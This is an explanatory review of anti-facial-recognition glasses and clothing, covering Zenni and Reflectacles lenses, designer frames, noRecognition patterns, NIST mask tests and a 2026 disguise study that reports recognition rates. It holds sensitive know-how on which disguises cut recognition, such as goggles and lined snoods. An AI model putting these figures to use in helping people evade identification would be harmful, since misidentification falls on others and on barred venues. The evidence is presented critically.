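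404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports an independent test of the Zenni coating. An iPhone would not unlock for someone wearing the glasses, and infrared photographs showed black patches over the eyes. But 404 Media warns that a database search still has a good chance of matching a photograph of the wearer taken in daylight with a normal camera. The article presents this as likely, not as a test result, though it makes sense because the lenses let visible light through.

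Nearly all the systems described so far compare ordinary photographs, which is hard to reconcile with Doud's claim that most face recognition uses infrared light. If Doud is right, such lenses would be widely useful.

The failed unlocking is also limited evidence about surveillance systems, because a phone stays locked whenever the match is uncertain. The test shows that the coating changes what an infrared camera records, but it doesn't measure how often a surveillance system would fail to match a face with the eyes blacked out.

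Morris, who bought a pair of Reflectacles, also does not report testing whether software could recognise him. In *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking*, he describes trying the dark-lensed glasses on several cameras. He could not see his eyes in the pictures, but ordinary sunglasses can hide the eyes too.

According to Zenni's small print, which Morris also quotes, the coating reflects 80.44% of near-infrared light, and results vary with the recognition technology and the surroundings. The company does not guarantee anonymity.

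### A bold design and a computed one

Handle With Care is a line of 3D-printed sunglasses by the New York designer Kerin Rose Gold, launched in July 2026 at $425 to $725. The sculptural frames are covered in crystals, and Gold took the idea from dazzle camouflage, the zigzag patterns that navies painted on warships in the First World War. She says each piece confounds face recognition, according to Eyestylist's *Fine art as fashion* (2026). Neither Eyestylist nor PetaPixel mentions a test of that claim.

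Gold's studio makes each pair to order, but that alone does not make the design personalised in the sense used here. Nothing in either description suggests that she computes it from the wearer's photographs.

In laboratory controls, random colours added nothing to the effect of a plain mask and random face paint did little, which gives some reason for doubt. A large sculptural frame might still work by covering the area around the eyes or reflecting light into the camera.

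Bill Swearingen, founder of the clothing brand noRecognition, ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse several computer-vision models at once, and the brand promises patterns that can confuse 11, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He unveiled the brand on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. The range includes a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt in runs of 50, and every item has a pattern generated for a single buyer.

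Swearingen's goal is what he calls a universal camouflage, a single pattern that works against many models. He says that beating any one model is easy but finding a pattern that beats many is hard. Each buyer gets a different pattern, but Fast Company does not mention him using buyers' photographs, so the patterns are better described as variants of a general pattern.

He also keeps his strongest patterns off his website so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This is a sensible way to address the weakness of shared designs, since an operator who buys one shirt learns little about the next. It also makes independent testing harder, because a good result for one shirt may not hold for another.

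These patterns have a different target from adversarial glasses. TechSpot explains that the wearer still appears in the footage, but the software may not flag her as a person. A face recognition system has its own detector, which looks for faces, and a patterned T-shirt leaves the face uncovered, though the neck gaiter could hide part of it, as any gaiter would. In the first public test, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. Swearingen says the test proved that the pattern works, and Donut Media planned to publish the video later.

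### What ordinary covering does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured how much plain face masks disrupt recognition. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, used software to draw single-colour masks on photographs of travellers at US borders. Algorithms then compared these pictures with unmasked photographs from the travellers' immigration applications, at thresholds that allowed one false match in 100,000.

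The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% when a mask covered about 70% of the face. Other algorithms that did well on bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

The median newer algorithm failed more often the higher the mask reached up the nose. Its failure rate rose by a factor of about 6 when the mask left the nose uncovered, 20 when it sat in the usual place and 30 when it came close to the eyes. With the same factors, an algorithm that fails on 0.5% of bare faces would fail on 3%, 10% and 15% of masked ones.

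Many algorithms also made more mistakes with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why. A fair control for a patterned accessory should therefore match its colours as well as its shape.

Developers quickly adapted their algorithms to masks. By November 2020, the median failure rate of algorithms submitted after mid-March was about 25% lower than that of earlier ones, and some developers had cut their failure rates by a factor of ten. The best algorithms by then handled masked faces about as well as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had handled unmasked faces.

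If a system can match 95% of people from the top third of their faces, frames that cover less than a tenth of the face have to get nearly all their effect from their pattern. The designer also has to assume that developers will train on whatever people commonly wear. But the NIST results come only from one-to-one comparisons of cooperative travellers looking towards a camera. Ngan and colleagues did not test patterned masks or measure the effect of glasses. Glasses also sit over the eyes, which a mask leaves uncovered.

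Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, provide some evidence about the eyes. They asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, without discussing what the technology could do, and got 120 ideas. The researchers tried out 50 and built seven disguises: three thin patterned snoods to pull over the face, safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera and two hats that light up the face. Thirty-nine people wore each disguise while walking up to a camera, as at an access gate. The software identified the wearer as whichever person it recognised in most frames of the video.

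The table shows how often face recognition named the right person among the 22 white participants, the largest group. The first two columns give results from the most accurate setup for each disguise. The last two give results from one 2024 model, QMagFace, for every disguise.

| Disguise | 2023 models, best setup | 2024 models, best setup | QMagFace, 39 people in the database | QMagFace, 3,000 people added |
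|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Glasses, lights off | 73% | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| Glasses, lights on | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |

The disguises lost much of their effect when the model changed. The snood with lines hid more than four in five of these people from the best 2023 setup, but fewer than one in four from the best 2024 setup. Adding 3,000 strangers to the database restored much of the effect of the snoods and goggles. Similarly, the forehead patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues worked better in the larger photograph collection.

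The three snoods presumably covered about the same area of the face, so the difference in results between the lines and the crosses suggests that a pattern chosen by eye can affect recognition. But snoods cover far more of the face than any glasses frame, and Petrelli and colleagues did not test a plain snood as a control.

The unlit glasses are the closest here to an ordinary pair. With the larger database, QMagFace recognised about 87% of all participants wearing them, against 95% with bare faces and only about 18% in goggles. Hiding the eyes evidently reduces recognition much more than putting a frame around them. This is mildly encouraging for infrared-blocking lenses at night, when a camera may have only infrared light. The goggles also show that a phone's failure to unlock proves little. Petrelli and colleagues included them after one researcher's phone would not unlock for someone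 in dusty safety goggles.

### Police, shop and border cameras

None of the works discussed here reports a controlled test of adversarial glasses on a camera in use by police, a shop or a border agency. The closest is Swearingen's own claim about his drive past the Flock camera, which concerns a car.

Evidence of whether patterned glasses work against cameras in use is hard to get. A wearer who walks past a camera and isn't stopped can't tell whether the glasses worked, because she may not be on the watchlist or the operator may have ignored the alert. The operator has no record of the people the system missed.

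Systems also miss people who wear nothing unusual. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police trial on London streets, with volunteers and good light, in which the system missed 11% of the people it should have identified. The camera's position can matter even more. When they mounted cameras above a corridor door and high in the corner of a hall, the older models often failed even on people in the milder disguises. A wearer could easily think her glasses had worked when the ceiling lights had caused the failure.

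Outsiders can't easily run their own tests on the systems in use. The artist Weckert, who sells a shirt with a computed pattern, demonstrates it on an open-source object detector and makes no claim about government systems, because no one outside can test those. Petrelli and colleagues wanted to use real surveillance cameras, but the system they could get was closed and would not connect to their software. They add that public reports on real uses of commercial systems are very rare. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* argues that the performance of deployed facial recognition systems in general is much harder to evaluate than near-perfect benchmark figures suggest.

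The London trial shows that a proper test is possible with the operator's help. Volunteers on a test watchlist could walk past the same camera with bare faces, in plain glasses and in patterned glasses. But an operator might be reluctant to publish the results, because buyers would learn which glasses work.

### Protection, evasion and fraud

Supporters see these products as a way to refuse surveillance they were never asked about. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Rachele Didero, founder of the clothing brand Cap_able, argues that people can decline cookies on a website but can't opt out in the physical world. Gold objects to a supermarket tracking her without permission when she has done nothing wrong. Others care as much about how the products look as about how well they work. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*,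 quotes a commentator who calls such fashion a visible sign of resistance even if it doesn't work perfectly.

Schneier, a security expert, worries that the clothing is mostly "security theater". He writes that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested design may stop working with the next version of the software. He doesn't want people to mistakenly rely on it. That risk is greatest for people with the best reasons to hide, such as a protester who would have stayed away or covered her face if she had known her glasses didn't work.

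The same product can also serve people whom the operators of a face recognition system have good reason to look for. Solir names casinos among the places where its glasses may help, and a gambler barred from a casino could try to use them to avoid being recognized.

Fraud usually requires impersonation, which infrared-blocking lenses can't provide. Border authorities have identified T-shirts with a printed face as a potential risk, according to Biometric Update's *T-shirts have become a facial recognition threat*, partly because a traveller can hide the shirt under a jacket until she needs it. Researchers propose to detect these shirts by checking where each face is on the body, and the check made no mistakes on their own images. It would not catch adversarial glasses, because the wearer's real face is where the check expects it.

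Dodging can also harm other people, because a system that fails to recognise the wearer may name somebody else. In the experiment by Petrelli and colleagues, the software mistook white participants for one particular man 55 times when they were bare-faced and about 950 times when they were disguised. There were ten disguised videos for every bare-faced one, so the rate per video rose less than twofold, but all those errors fell on the same man. A universal pattern could make this worse if it pulls many wearers towards the same few identities.

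Morris reports that Zenni's terms make the wearer responsible for complying with anti-masking laws, biometric identification laws and the rules of private property, so a shop or casino that forbids such glasses could still turn the wearer away. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects that adversarial clothing could be banned if it proved effective.
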